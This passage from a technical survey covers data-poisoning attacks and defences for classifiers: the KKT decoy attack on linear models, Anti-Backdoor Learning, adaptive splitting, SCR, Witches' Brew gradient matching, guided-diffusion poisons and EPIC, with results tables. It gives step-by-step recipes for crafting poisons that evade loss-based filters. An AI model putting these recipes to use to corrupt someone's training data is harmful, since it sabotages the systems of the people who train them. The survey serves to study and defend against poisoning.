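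1. Train a model on the clean data and find test examples on which its loss is high. Reverse their labels, add one or more copies of them to the clean data, and train again. The new weights are the decoy. They should do badly on the test set but still fit the clean training data reasonably well.
2. Look for poisons that would make the defender's training arrive at the decoy. When the loss is convex, this happens if the pull of the poisons on the weights exactly cancels the pull of the clean data at the decoy.
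3. Accept only poisons whose loss under the decoy is below a chosen limit, and which also pass the distance-based checks.
4. Repeat this for several decoys and keep the most damaging result.

If the attack succeeds, the defender's model is close to the decoy, so the poisons have a low loss under the defender's model too.

In the small regression example, suppose the attacker wants the slope to be 0.5. At that slope, the sum of each clean point's input times its residual is 30 × (1 − 0.5) = 15. A single poison has to cancel this sum, so its input times its residual must be −15. At an input of 4, the residual would have to be −3.75, giving a squared residual of 14.1, which a filter would catch immediately. At an input of 10, a residual of −1.5 is enough. The line predicts 5 there, so the poison is (10, 3.5).

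The poison point has a squared residual of 2.25, compared with 4 for the clean point (4, 4), so the filter removes the clean point and the slope drops to 0.43. Further rounds, as in TRIM, keep removing the same point. A reference model trained only on clean data would have a slope of 1 and give this poison a squared residual of 42, but Koh and colleagues assume that the defender has no such model.

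The hinge loss makes these attacks even easier. With squared error or cross-entropy, an example that the model fits better also moves the weights less, unless its features are larger. With the hinge loss, the size of the loss doesn't matter as long as it is positive, so a poison with a loss of 0.1 moves the weights as much as one with the same features and a loss of 5. The attacker can therefore set the limit in step 3 very low without weakening the poison, if suitable features exist.

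This method, which the paper calls the KKT attack after the optimality conditions in step 2, is also fast. On two processor cores, it took 27 seconds to produce poisons that raised the test error on a spam dataset to 17%. A gradient attack on the full bilevel problem took 286 minutes to reach the same error, even with a graphics processor. It spent most of that time on calculations with the inverse of the matrix of second derivatives, which the KKT attack doesn't need.

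### Results on spam and film reviews

Koh and colleagues tested their attacks on the SVM with two datasets, classifying Enron emails as spam or ordinary mail and IMDB film reviews as positive or negative. They ran each set of poisons against five defences, including the loss defence, and judged each set by the defence that worked best against it. With 3% poison, the test error rose from 3% to 24% on Enron and from 12% to 29% on IMDB. The same defences had defeated all the earlier attacks that Koh and colleagues tried.

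The results for the loss defence alone show how much the attack depends on the two techniques. An earlier attack, published by the same three researchers in 2017, repeatedly adds the permitted point with the highest loss under the current model. pGAN's generator is trained towards a similar goal. The 2017 attack's poisons often still have a high loss after training, and the loss defence limited the test error on Enron to 10.0%. The new version still picks points with a high loss under the current model, but only from those with a low loss under the decoy, and it got past the loss defence.

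Concentration mattered just as much for the gradient attack. Without it, the poisons ended up far apart, and the loss defence removed many of them even though they satisfied the distance-based limits that the attacker had imposed. The error under that defence stayed at or below 11%.

Text makes the attack somewhat harder because its features are word counts, which must be whole numbers. The attackers compute ideal poisons with fractional counts, then round each count up or down at random so that the average stays the same. Rounding scatters the poisons and occasionally raises a poison's loss enough for the filter to catch it. Koh and colleagues compensate by including two or three copies of each rounded poison.

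The attack also worked on the ten-class MNIST digit task, where 3% poison produced a test error of 13.7% under the loss defence and 15.2% under a defence that removes points far from the centre of their class. It did less damage on two simpler image tasks, telling 1s from 7s and dogs from fish. For both, the 2017 work had already proved limits on what an attacker could achieve against certain distance-based filters. The data, as well as the attacker's skill, therefore affects how far a filter can be evaded.

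### Stronger regularisation can make the attack worse

Regularisation, the penalty on large weights that most linear models already use, reduces the influence that any single example can have. But Koh and colleagues found that increasing it can make a model more vulnerable to poisoning, because the model becomes less able to fit the few poisoned examples separately from the clean ones.

Suppose the poisoned emails contain a word that ordinary mail never uses. A model with a weak penalty can give that word a large weight and so fit the poisons without changing how it classifies ordinary mail. A strong penalty discourages any single large weight, so training spreads the change over many smaller weights, including those of common words, and the model makes more mistakes on clean mail. The neural network that Müller and colleagues tested, by contrast, was flexible enough to fit the poisons without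 losing accuracy elsewhere.

### What the attacker has to know

The attacker in these experiments sees the clean training data and the test set and knows how the defender will train the model, which is more than most real attackers would know.

Koh and colleagues give two reasons for assuming that the attacker knows the test set. The first is the general security principle that a defence should hold even against a well-informed opponent. The second is that some attackers do know the test set, because they choose it. For example, someone who wants a fake-news classifier to accept every article from a particular website knows which articles matter, while the defender doesn't. The second reason is stronger for targeted attacks than for the availability attacks in the experiments, where the test set is a sample of ordinary data. For availability attacks, they show that an attacker without the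 test set can still do considerable damage.

The attacker's knowledge of the training procedure matters more for the loss defence. On Enron, the defence regained some of its strength when the defender used a different optimiser or loss function from the one the attacker had planned for. The poisons have a low loss under the decoy, but this protects them less from removal the further the defender's model ends up from the decoy. A defender can't count on this, because an attacker may guess the procedure correctly or prepare for several.

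The restriction to linear models also helps the attacker. With a convex loss, training has only one solution, so the attacker can check that the chosen poisons lead to the decoy. A neural network can reach many different solutions depending on its starting weights and the order of its data, so the same calculation can't guarantee that it will reach the decoy.

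## Anti-Backdoor Learning: when poisoned examples have the lowest loss

Backdoor poisons usually have a low loss without any effort from the attacker, whereas attackers of linear models have to plan carefully to achieve this. The reason is that a neural network tends to learn the trigger before it learns the real task. *Anti-Backdoor Learning* (Li, Koren and colleagues, 2021) uses this in a defence called ABL, which looks for poisons among the examples with the lowest loss and then makes the network unlearn them. The defender controls the training but has no trusted data and doesn't know how many poisons the dataset contains, if any.

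### Why the network learns the trigger first

Suppose a two-class model starts with all its weights at zero, so it gives each label a probability of 0.5. It trains on a batch of 100 images. Ten are poisons, all with the same patch and the label A. Of the 90 clean images, 60 have a brown background, with 33 of those labeled A and 27 labeled B.

Each image pushes the weights of its features towards its own label with a strength of 0.5. The ten poisons all push the patch's weight the same way, for a total of 5. The pushes on the background's weight mostly cancel, leaving (33 − 27) × 0.5 = 3. With a step size of 0.1, the patch's weight becomes 0.5 and the background's 0.3. The loss of a poison without a brown background falls from 0.693 to 0.474. The average loss of the 60 clean images falls only to 0.689, because the step lowers the loss of 33 of them and raises the loss of the other 27.

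This is shortcut learning, as with DeepConfuse's perturbations, but here only some of the images contain the shortcut. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling*, observed it by adding a small two-layer branch beside a larger network and training both together. In the first epochs, the small branch responded to the trigger more often than the large network did, but classified clean images less accurately. That branch includes a component meant to focus on triggers, so simplicity may not explain the whole difference.

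### The loss of poisons in the first epochs

Li and colleagues poisoned 10% of CIFAR-10 with each of nine backdoor attacks and trained WideResNet-16-1, a small image network, on each poisoned dataset. For all nine attacks, the average loss fell much faster on the poisoned images than on the clean ones. For six of them, the average loss on the poisoned images was almost zero after two epochs. The other three were SIG, which adds a faint wave pattern to correctly labelled images, and feature collision (FC) and the latent backdoor attack (LBA), which both work on the network's internal features.

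The loss on poisoned examples fell fastest for the attacks with the highest success rates. For BadNets, it also fell faster at a poisoning rate of 10% than at 5% or 1%. Li and colleagues argue that attackers can't easily avoid this, because a trigger that is hard to learn either works less well or needs more poisoned examples.

*BackdoorBench* (2024), a benchmark of backdoor attacks and defences, describes the same pattern in most cases. But in some BadNets cases, the poisons' loss was not lower than the clean data's, so even the simplest patch doesn't guarantee the effect.

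### Why a plain low-loss filter fails

Li and colleagues give two reasons why removing the examples with the lowest loss after, say, five epochs doesn't work as a defence. First, the measured losses are averages, and some individual poisons still have a high loss. Leaving a few of these in the training set can be enough, since some attacks succeed with only 50 or 100 poisons. Second, many clean images also reach a low loss if training continues for long enough, for example beyond epoch 20. In addition, a poison has a low loss only once the network has learned the trigger, so the backdoor already exists by the time the poison can be found this way.

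After 20 epochs of ordinary training on CIFAR-10 with 10% BadNets poison, only 26% of the 500 images with the lowest loss were poisons, compared with the 10% expected from picking images at random. The share was 21% on a subset of ImageNet and 89% on GTSRB, a dataset of German traffic signs.

### Holding the loss near 0.5

ABL widens the gap by stopping the network from fitting clean images too well. For the first 20 epochs, it replaces each example's loss ℓ with

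sign(ℓ − γ) × ℓ, where γ = 0.5

Training lowers an example's loss as usual while it is above 0.5. Once the loss drops below 0.5, the sign of its gradient flips and training raises it again. Li and colleagues call this local gradient ascent. A loss of 0.5 corresponds to a probability of 0.61 for the given label, so the network can classify a clean image correctly but not confidently.

The rule applies to poisons too, so it should also push their loss back up to 0.5. Li and colleagues say that poisons escape because their loss falls so quickly. This is probably because the gradient shrinks as the loss falls. At a loss of 0.5, the derivative of the loss with respect to the label's score is −0.39, but once the label's probability has jumped to 0.99, the derivative is only −0.01, so the reversed gradient raises the poison's loss very slowly.

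With this change, the 1% of images with the lowest loss were all BadNets poisons in each of the three datasets. Thresholds of 1.0 and 1.5 gave the same precision, although training was less stable at 1.5.

### Unlearning 500 images

The complete procedure on CIFAR-10 takes 100 epochs:

1. Train for 20 epochs with local gradient ascent.
2. Isolate the 1% of images with the lowest loss.
3. Train normally for 60 epochs on the whole dataset, including the poisons, to recover accuracy on clean images.
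4. Spend the last 20 epochs unlearning, by lowering the average loss on the other images while raising it on the isolated ones. The learning rate is 0.0001, a thousandth of its initial value, which limits the damage to the rest of the network.

CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, so at a 10% poisoning rate 5,000 of them are poisoned. ABL isolates 500 images. Even at 100% precision, its recall is only 10%, and 4,500 poisoned images remain in the training set.

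When Li and colleagues discarded the 500 images and retrained from scratch, BadNets still succeeded 100% of the time, so filtering this way would be useless. Unlearning works better because all the poisoned images depend on the same link between trigger and label, so weakening it for 500 images also weakens it for the other 4,500.

Averaging the loss separately for each group also gives the isolated images a large influence. All 500 isolated images weaken the link, while only 4,500 of the other 49,500 images, or 9%, strengthen it. If each poisoned image has an equally strong effect before averaging, the weakening effect is about 11 times as strong as the strengthening one. The ratio falls to about 2 with 50% poison and 1.4 with 70%. The results follow the same trend. With 50% poison, ABL reduced the success of four attacks from 100% to between 5% and 27%, but with 70%, two of the four still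 succeeded more than 60% of the time.

At the standard rate of 10%, the results on CIFAR-10 were:

| Attack | Success without defence, with ABL | Clean accuracy without defence, with ABL |
|---|---|---|
| BadNets (fixed patch) | 100%, 3.04% | 85.43%, 86.11% |
| Blend (faint pattern over the whole image) | 100%, 16.23% | 84.51%, 84.06% |
| Dynamic (a generator makes a different trigger for each image) | 100%, 18.46% | 83.88%, 85.34% |
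| SIG (wave pattern, correct labels) | 99.46%, 0.09% | 84.16%, 88.27% |
| FC (feature collision) | 88.52%, 0.08% | 83.32%, 82.36% |
| Average of ten attacks | 97.73%, 7.69% | 83.55%, 84.76% |

SIG and FC were among the attacks whose loss fell more slowly, but ABL removed them almost completely. When ABL isolates the poisoned images, their loss only has to be lower than that of clean images. Blend was harder to remove, possibly because its trigger mixes with the background and resembles patterns in clean images.

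Removing the backdoor accounts for only part of the gains in clean accuracy. In step 3, ABL also trains on randomly cropped and flipped images, which improves accuracy. Li and colleagues trained the undefended networks without this augmentation because it weakens backdoors, so it may also have contributed to ABL's lower attack success rates.

### A high-loss filter on the same data

After two epochs, the BadNets poisons have a loss close to zero. If a defender instead removed the 3% of images with the highest loss at that point, almost all of the 1,500 discarded images would be clean ones that the network hasn't learned yet. The 5,000 poisons would stay, and their share of the dataset would rise from 10% to 10.3%. A stricter filter that removed 30% of the images would raise that share to 14.3% and discard most of the difficult clean examples.

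A reference model trained on clean data would give these poisons a high loss instead, because it has never learned the patch.

Xu, Yang and colleagues (2025) mistakenly write in one passage of *CLIP-Guided Backdoor Defense through Entropy-Based Poisoned Dataset Separation* that ABL gives less weight to examples with higher losses. ABL does the reverse, as their introduction implies.

### Triggers that the network learns slowly

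Xu and colleagues tested ABL against eleven attacks on CIFAR-10, most with 5% of the training data poisoned. ABL reduced the success rate of BadNets to 1.1% and that of SIG to 0.4%. But WaNet, which slightly warps each image, still succeeded 81.2% of the time, and BPP, which reduces the number of colours, succeeded 99.8% of the time.

Two other attacks in this test, FLIP and GCB, change only the labels. The training images contain no added pattern for the network to learn quickly, so these poisons behave like ordinary mislabelled images and keep a high loss. ABL had no effect on either attack, and their success rates were 99.6% and 100%. A check for high loss is better suited to such poisons.

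*Backdoor Defense via Adaptively Splitting Poisoned Dataset* (Gao, Bai and colleagues, 2023) reports a much better result for ABL on WaNet, with an attack success rate of only 2.2%. But the researchers searched for the best ABL settings for each attack, which a defender who doesn't know the trigger can't do. Even then, clean accuracy fell from 93.6% to 84.1%, because the isolated set also contained clean images, which the network then unlearned.

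ABL's effectiveness also depends on the dataset. On CIFAR-100, Zhu and colleagues found that ABL reduced the attack success rate of BadNets to 0.89% but left that of SIG at 97.61%. SIG can only use images that already belong to the target class, and each of the 100 classes has just 500 training images, so the network has fewer examples from which to learn the wave pattern.

Attackers can also slow learning with cover images, which contain the trigger but keep their correct labels. If there are as many cover images as poisons, the trigger predicts the target label only about half the time. A network that relied on the trigger alone would give that label a probability of about 0.5, for a loss of 0.69, above ABL's threshold.

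### Rare poisons and clean datasets

When 1% of CIFAR-10's training images are poisoned, there are 500 poisons, the same as the number of images ABL isolates. Li and colleagues found that ABL still worked at this rate, reducing the success rate of BadNets to 3.01% and of Dynamic to 13.36%. They don't report ABL's results at lower rates, although four of the six attacks they tried succeed nearly 100% of the time with only 0.5% poison. At that rate there are 250 poisons, so at least half of the 500 isolated images are clean, and with 50 poisons at least 90% are clean.

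If the dataset contains no poison, ABL isolates the 500 clean images with the lowest loss and unlearns those. In Li and colleagues' test on CIFAR-10, this lowered accuracy only slightly, from 89.12% to 88.41%. Zhu and colleagues measured a drop from 91.19% to 70.35% on the same dataset, and from 99.33% to 83.90% on traffic signs. Neither paper explains the discrepancy. The unlearning stage may be sensitive to its settings, since the formula lets the loss on the isolated images rise without limit.

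Zhu and colleagues' own defence avoids this problem by not isolating any images. They train the small branch to learn the trigger and the main network to give different outputs from the branch, then discard the branch. On clean CIFAR-10, accuracy fell by less than a percentage point, to 90.37%.

### Splitting the data by how fast the loss falls

Gao and colleagues keep two pools of images instead of isolating a small set once. The network trains with labels on the clean pool but without labels on the suspect pool, so it can learn from the suspect images without learning the link between trigger and label. Their method, adaptive splitting, has three stages:

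1. Start with ten trusted images per class in the clean pool, and put the entire dataset in the suspect pool. Every five epochs, move the ten images with the lowest loss in each class into the clean pool.
2. From epoch 60, fill the clean pool with the half of the dataset that has the lowest loss.
3. From epoch 90, copy the network, train the copy for one epoch on the whole dataset with its labels, and measure how much each image's loss falls. Add the images with the smallest reductions to the clean pool, then discard the copy.

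In the first two stages, a low loss indicates a clean image, the reverse of ABL. The network hasn't trained on the poisoned images' labels, so their loss stays high. However, difficult clean images also have a high loss, so the first two stages can't distinguish them from poisoned images.

The third stage separates poisoned examples from hard clean ones by how fast their loss falls. Suppose a poisoned image and a blurry cat photo both have a loss of 3. After one epoch of training with labels, the poisoned image's loss might be 0.1 and the cat photo's 2.6. The reductions are 2.9 and 0.4, so only the cat photo goes into the clean pool. Without this stage, clean accuracy reached only about 80%.

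Adaptive splitting reduced the average success rate of six attacks on CIFAR-10 from 99.4% to 1.1%, while clean accuracy fell from 94.2% to 93.3%. It took about three times as long as ABL. The defence still worked against all four attacks that Gao and colleagues tried when three of the trusted images were poisoned, but with four poisoned, two of the attacks succeeded about 99% of the time.

### Attacks designed to slow the loss

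An attacker who knows about this defence could look for a trigger whose poisoned images show only a small drop in loss. Gao and colleagues tried to build one by training a surrogate model on clean data, then adjusting a whole-image trigger over 200 steps so that poisoned images produced small gradients in the surrogate and clean images produced large ones. Small gradients change the weights only slightly, so the loss on poisoned images should fall slowly.

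The attack succeeded 99.8% of the time without a defence but only 1.4% of the time against adaptive splitting. Gao and colleagues suggest that the trigger transfers poorly because they optimised it on a surrogate and the defender trains a different network. The surrogate had also finished training, whereas the defence measures loss reductions partway through. Unlike Koh and colleagues, Gao and colleagues didn't predict the defender's model.

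Zhu and colleagues came closer by adjusting their triggers while the surrogate was training, to keep its predictions on the poisons uncertain. Their attack succeeded 99.99% of the time without a defence and 0% of the time against their own defence, and they also blame the failure on poor transfer. Neither group reports testing its attack on ABL, so these results don't show whether ABL would withstand a trigger designed to be learned slowly.

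### Detectors that use loss as a starting point

In *Progressive Poisoned Data Isolation for Training-time Backdoor Defense*, Chen, Wu and Zhou (2023) use loss only to choose the initial groups of probable poisons and probable clean images. After training with local gradient ascent, they take the 1% of images with the lowest loss as probable poisons and the 20% with the highest loss as probable clean images. They find the network's internal features that respond much more strongly to the first group, and use these to split the whole dataset in two. They add the images that look clean to the clean group and repeat the process.

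BadNets still succeeded 99.81% of the time after one round, but only 0.54% after two. Even when Chen and colleagues replaced 80% of the probable poisons in the starting group with clean images, recall stayed above 99% for all five attacks they tested. However, the method assumes that the dataset contains poison.

Xu and colleagues use CLIP, a public model trained to match images with captions, as their reference model. They flag an image if its label's loss under CLIP is among the highest 10%, or if its loss in the suspect network is among the lowest 10% after five epochs. The first check finds wrong labels, including those in FLIP and GCB, and the second finds triggers on correctly labelled images.

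After unlearning the flagged images, the average success rate across the eleven attacks was 0.2%, compared with 43.7% for ABL. The rule produces many false positives because it always flags at least 10% of the dataset. With 5% poison, at least half of the flagged images are clean. The rule also depends on CLIP recognising the classes. On photographs of house numbers, where CLIP was only 13.4% accurate, the BPP attack still succeeded 100% of the time.

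### Clean-reference residuals

*SCR* (Yang, Huang et al., 2026) detects poisons from a network's internal features rather than from the loss. It needs 30 trusted images per class and a network trained on the suspect data. For each image, it finds the weighted average of trusted images from the same class that best matches the image's internal features, and subtracts it. The remainder, or residual, is the part that this average doesn't match. An unusual clean image can also have a large residual, so SCR looks for a direction that many residuals in a class share, as they would if the images contained the same trigger. It flags images only in classes where the shift in this direction is exceptionally strong.

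Yang and colleagues didn't compare SCR with ABL. Their closest baseline is Confusion Training, which adds deliberately mislabelled clean images during training so that the network can no longer fit ordinary images but can still fit triggers. The examples it fits anyway are the suspects. The table shows average results on CIFAR-10 from the two papers, which used different attacks and poisoning rates:

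| Test | Detector | Recall | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues, seven attacks | ABL | 90.64% | 1.07% |
| | Adaptive splitting | 94.74% | 47.70% |
| | Progressive isolation | 99.95% | 0.06% |
| Yang and colleagues, twelve attacks | Confusion Training | 80.27% | 2.84% |
| | SCR | 99.71% | 1.96% |

ABL's recall here is higher than its usual settings allow. Isolating 1% of the dataset could catch at most 500 of the 2,500 poisoned images. The reported rates imply that Chen and colleagues isolated about 5.5% of the images, close to the true poisoning rate of 5%, which a defender wouldn't know. Adaptive splitting has a high false-positive rate because it treats half the dataset as suspect, but training still uses those images without their labels.

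Confusion Training failed completely on some attacks, which its average doesn't show. It found all the Blend poisons but none from BPP or from Adap-Blend, an attack that uses cover images. SCR found at least 98% of the poisons in every test and flagged nothing in the three clean datasets.

SCR is less precise when poisons are rare. With 1% BadNets poison on CIFAR-10, it had a recall of 98.2% and a false-positive rate of 1.02%, so it flagged about 491 poisons and 505 clean images. SCR also relies on the attacker targeting a single class, whose shift stands out from those of the other classes. When Yang and colleagues removed the class check and examined every class, the average false-positive rate rose to between 47% and 63%.

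## Gradient matching and guided diffusion: correctly labelled poisons

Backdoor poisons usually share a trigger, which a defender can look for. An attacker who wants a network to misclassify one particular test image doesn't need a trigger. *Witches' Brew* (Geiping, Fowl and colleagues, 2020) showed how to do this with correctly labelled images that look unaltered. In the paper's example, an attacker wants a system that classifies images of luggage to pass one particular bag as safe, and can make faint changes to a small fraction of the training images. A person checks and labels every image without noticing the changes, and the trained system works normally except on that bag.

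The victim trains the network from scratch, starting from random weights that the attacker doesn't know. Earlier targeted attacks such as Poison Frogs worked mainly when the victim reused a trained network and retrained only its last layer. The attacker could then make the poisons' features resemble the target image's features in the layers that stayed fixed. When Geiping and colleagues tried the Poison Frogs objective on a ResNet-18 trained from scratch, it succeeded only 1.25% of the time.

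### Direction and size of a gradient

Suppose the attacker wants the network to classify a particular photograph of an otter as a Labrador. Training on that photograph with the label "Labrador" would achieve this, but a person would notice the wrong label, and a high-loss filter might flag the photograph. The attacker instead alters real Labrador photographs so that training on them moves the weights in the same direction as training on the mislabelled otter would.

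Write L_t for the loss of the otter photograph with the label "Labrador", g_t for the gradient of that loss with respect to the weights, and g_p for the gradient of the poisons' own training loss. A training step of size α on the poisons changes the weights w by −αg_p. If the step is small, the target loss changes by approximately the dot product of its gradient with the change in the weights:

L_t(w − αg_p) − L_t(w) ≈ −α (g_t · g_p)

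The target loss therefore falls whenever the two gradients are less than 90 degrees apart.

In a model with two weights, let g_t be (3, 4) and the step size 0.1. A poison with the gradient (0.3, 0.4) has a dot product of 0.9 + 1.6 = 2.5 with g_t, so one step lowers the target loss by about 0.25. A poison with the gradient (−4, 3) moves the weights ten times as far, but its dot product is −12 + 12 = 0, so to first order it doesn't change the target loss.

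A poison's loss affects the size of its gradient but doesn't determine its direction. In a two-class network, two poisons whose scores respond about equally strongly to the weights could have losses of 0.105 and 4.6. A high-loss filter would keep the first poison and remove the second, even though the second doesn't help the attacker.

Size still affects how quickly the attack works. In a batch of 128 images with one poison, the drop of 0.25 shrinks to 0.002. But over 40 epochs, a network training on a dataset with 500 poisons processes poisons 20,000 times in total, so small pushes in a consistent direction can add up.

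### How Witches' Brew makes its poisons

The attacker minimises one minus the cosine of the angle between the two gradients:

1 − (g_t · g_p) / (|g_t| |g_p|)

Here g_p is the sum of the gradients of all the poisons. The result is 0 for the poison gradient (0.3, 0.4) in the example and 1 for (−4, 3). Dividing by the lengths removes the effect of the gradients' sizes, which vary too much during training for the attacker to match. When Geiping and colleagues tried to match size as well as direction, the attack's success rate fell from 91.25% to 61.25%, although matching both worked better on very narrow networks.

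The attack has five steps:

1. Take a network already trained on clean data and keep its weights fixed. Choose images to alter from the class that the network should assign to the target.
2. Add a small random change to each image, within the pixel limit.
3. Crop, shift and flip the images at random, as the victim probably will during training, and compute their gradients.
4. Adjust the pixels to bring the summed gradient closer to the direction of g_t. Repeat steps 3 and 4 for 250 rounds.
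5. Run the whole procedure from eight random starts and keep the set with the best match.

Without the random crops and flips, the attack succeeded much less often against a victim that augmented its data this way, only 32.5% of the time.

Step 4 requires the same mixed second derivative as the one-step gradient of the 2017 attack, but only for the poisons and the target image. The attacker therefore doesn't need the rest of the training data, and can download a trained network instead of training one. MetaPoison, an earlier attack on networks trained from scratch, needs about as much computation as 8,900 epochs of ordinary training. Geiping and colleagues estimate that MetaPoison would take more than 500 GPU-days to poison ImageNet, while their own attack takes less than four GPU-hours.

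The attacker matches the gradients at one set of weights, but the victim's weights keep changing. Geiping and colleagues prove that if the angle between the full training gradient and g_t stays below 90 degrees by a fixed margin, and the steps are small enough, the target loss falls at every step and its gradient approaches zero. The printed condition on the step size inverts the ratio of the two gradient lengths, but the proof in the appendix gives it correctly.

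The proof assumes that the alignment lasts, so they measured it during training. On clean data, the average alignment was positive at first and then turned negative, which means ordinary training was by then making the network less likely to give the target the wrong label. On poisoned data, the average stayed positive throughout.

### Success rates

| Victim | Poisons | Pixel limit | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
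| ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 | 500 (1%) | 16/255 | 90% |
| ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, benchmark of 100 cases | 500 (1%) | 8/255 | 45% |
| VGG11 on the same benchmark, poisons made on ResNet-18 | 500 (1%) | 8/255 | 8% |
| ResNet-18 on ImageNet | about 640 (0.05%) | 8/255 | 80% |
| Google Cloud AutoML on ImageNet | 0.1% | 32/255 | 1 run in 5 |

The attack counts as successful only if the network gives the target the label the attacker chose. Accuracy on other images fell by only about 0.1 percentage points. Using six networks of three types to make the poisons raised the success rate on VGG11 from 8% to 35%. The attack still succeeded in all five runs when the victim used a random half of the poisoned ImageNet data.

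Most of these averages come from ten pairs of target image and chosen label, and some targets are much easier to attack than others. *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?* (2025) found large differences in success even among 100 CIFAR-10 test images of planes. Success per target also drops when several targets are attacked at once. With 1% poison, it fell from 90% for one target to 36% for four.

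### Starting from generated images

Witches' Brew starts from randomly chosen clean images, and the pixel limit keeps each poison close to its starting point. Yang, Liu and Mirzasoleiman (2022), in *Not All Poisons are Created Equal*, found that few of these starting points yield effective poisons. They tried different combinations of 500 gradient-matching poisons, and the smallest subset they found that still made the attack succeed contained only 8% of them, or about 40 images.

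Souri, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *Generating Potent Poisons and Backdoors from Scratch with Guided Diffusion*, generate better starting images with a diffusion model, a network trained to remove noise from images. The model starts from pure noise and removes a little at each step. At every step it predicts the noise ε that is still in the image, which also gives an estimate x̂ of the finished picture. The attacker computes a loss on x̂ and adds its gradient to the predicted noise:

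ε̂ = ε + s ∇ℓ(x̂)

The gradient is taken with respect to the current noisy image, and s sets the strength of the guidance. The model subtracts the predicted noise, so the image moves in the direction that lowers ℓ.

The guidance combines a trained classifier's cross-entropy for the intended class, which keeps a generated dog looking like a dog, with the gradient-matching loss. The gradient-matching loss has a very low strength because stronger guidance would spoil the image or push it into the target's class. pGAN's α setting balances similar aims, but its generator has to learn the attack during training. Guided diffusion uses an ordinary diffusion model, which the attacker steers only while it generates images.

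The full attack generates more images than it needs, refines them with Witches' Brew within the usual limit on pixel changes, and keeps those with the lowest matching loss. The selected images replace randomly chosen training images of the same class.

To guide generation, Souri and colleagues match each image's gradient to the target separately instead of matching the sum. For example, the gradients (7, −1) and (−1, 9) add up to (6, 8), which points in the same direction as the target (3, 4), although neither does so alone. A victim who collected only one of those two images would train on a gradient poorly aligned with the target. Separate matching avoids this, which should matter most when there are few poisons.

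The generated images often take on the target's colours while still showing the intended class. With few poisons, the attack did much better than Witches' Brew against ResNet-18:

| Dataset and pixel limit | Poisons | Witches' Brew | Guided diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 16/255 | 25 | 0% | 30% |
| CIFAR-10, 16/255 | 50 | 20% | 70% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 50 | 0% | 10% |
| ImageNet, 8/255 | 100 | 10% | 50% |
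| ImageNet, 16/255 | 100 | 20% | 80% |

Each figure is again an average over ten pairs of target and label. Souri and colleagues don't report what happens if the attacker makes more ordinary Witches' Brew poisons than needed and keeps only the best, so some of the gain may come from selection instead of the diffusion model. The attack also takes more preparation, since it needs a diffusion model trained on similar data.

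In a check of the labels, people classified 500 generated images and 500 real ones from CIFAR-10. They agreed with the intended label for 96.8% of the generated images and 93% of the real ones. The test used generated images from before their final refinement.

### Defences in the two papers

Geiping and colleagues tested an outlier filter based on the network's internal features. They poisoned 4% of CIFAR-10, or 2,000 of the 5,000 images in one class. The filter removed 500 images, of which 248 were poisons, a recall of about 12%. Random removal would have caught 200.

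They also tested differentially private training, which clips long gradients and adds noise to limit the influence of any single example. *On the Effectiveness of Mitigating Data Poisoning Attacks with Gradient Shaping* (2020) had proposed this kind of defence after finding that the gradients of poisoned data were much larger than those of clean data and pointed in different directions. Clipping doesn't affect a short gradient, however closely it matches the direction the attacker wants, so the defence has to rely mostly on noise against gradient matching. Adding enough noise to push the attack's success rate below 15% reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10 by more than 20 percentage points.

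Souri and colleagues tuned their defences to preserve accuracy. Against 50 guided-diffusion poisons, differentially private training reduced the attack's success rate from 70% to 50%, as did spectral signatures, another outlier filter on internal features. Mixup, which trains on blends of pairs of images, reduced it to 40%.

### The loss of correctly labelled poisons

Neither attack paper reports the loss of its poisons. An image with a correct label and only faint changes probably has an ordinary loss, but this is an inference that can fail. The adversarial poisons of Fowl and colleagues also have correct labels and faint changes, yet networks trained on clean data misclassify most of them. However, those poisons were made to maximise the loss, while gradient matching optimises only the direction of the gradient.

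In later work on defences, Yang and colleagues dropped the examples with the highest loss while training on gradient-matching poisons, using several thresholds. This removed mainly clean images and did not eliminate the roughly 40 poisons that made the attack work.

However, these poisons don't have an entirely normal loss. Liu, Yang and Mirzasoleiman (2022), in *Friendly Noise against Adversarial Noise*, plotted the training loss around poisoned images and found that the effective ones are in small regions of high loss. The two results are compatible because the perturbation can raise an image's loss above that of its unaltered version but still leave it below the loss of many difficult clean images.

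*META-SIFT* (Zeng, Pan and colleagues, 2022) introduced a method for finding a small clean subset of a poisoned dataset. It looks for a split in which a network trained on one part has a high loss on the other, on the theory that poisons differ from clean data. *SAGE* (Han, Atefi and colleagues, 2026) turned the method into a filter by discarding the 1,000 images it ranked least likely to be clean. On CIFAR-10 with 500 gradient-matching poisons, the discarded images included between 24 and 59 poisons, depending on the pixel limit. Random choice would have caught ten. The ranking is therefore better than chance, but it catches only 5% to 12% of the poisons.

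A low-loss filter also has little to detect, because there is no trigger for the network to learn early. Researchers have tested ABL only on backdoor versions of these attacks, in which the attacker matches gradients for images with a trigger but leaves the trigger out of the training data. Liu and colleagues report that ABL reduced the success of one such attack, Sleeper Agent, from 83% to 67%, while accuracy fell from 91.6% to 81.3%. Souri and colleagues found a larger reduction in success, from 48% to 28%, for their guided-diffusion backdoor with 50 poisons, while accuracy fell by 2.2 points.

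Guided-diffusion poisons may be even harder to detect by loss than those of Witches' Brew. The classifier guidance directly lowers the cross-entropy of the starting images, so a clean reference model should assign them low loss. The later refinement could raise the loss again, but nobody appears to have measured the final loss.

### Dropping images with isolated gradients

Yang and colleagues' own defence, EPIC, compares gradients instead of losses. Effective poisons start from different images and each approaches the target's gradient along its own path. During training, their gradients therefore differ from those of ordinary images in the class and also from one another. EPIC uses this as follows:

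1. Train normally for 10 to 30 epochs.
2. In each class, choose a set of representative images, called medoids, so that every image's gradient is close to that of some medoid.
3. Assign every image to its nearest medoid, and drop any medoid that has no other image assigned to it.
4. Continue training, and repeat steps 2 and 3 every few epochs.

For example, suppose three images in a class have the gradients (1, 0), (1.1, 0) and (0.9, 0.1), and a fourth has (3, 4). With two medoids, the best choice is (1, 0) and (3, 4). The fourth image represents only itself, so EPIC drops it. To save computation, EPIC uses the gradient at the input to the last layer instead of the gradient for all the weights.

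Yang and colleagues tested EPIC on the benchmark's 100 poisoned versions of CIFAR-10, with 200 epochs of training:

| Medoids, as a share of the data | Attack success | Test accuracy | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 45% | 94.95% | 1 h 18 min |
| 10% | 2.3% | 92.50% | 1 h 50 min |
| 20% | 1.0% | 89.71% | 1 h 35 min |
| 30% | 0.7% | 87.05% | 1 h 28 min |
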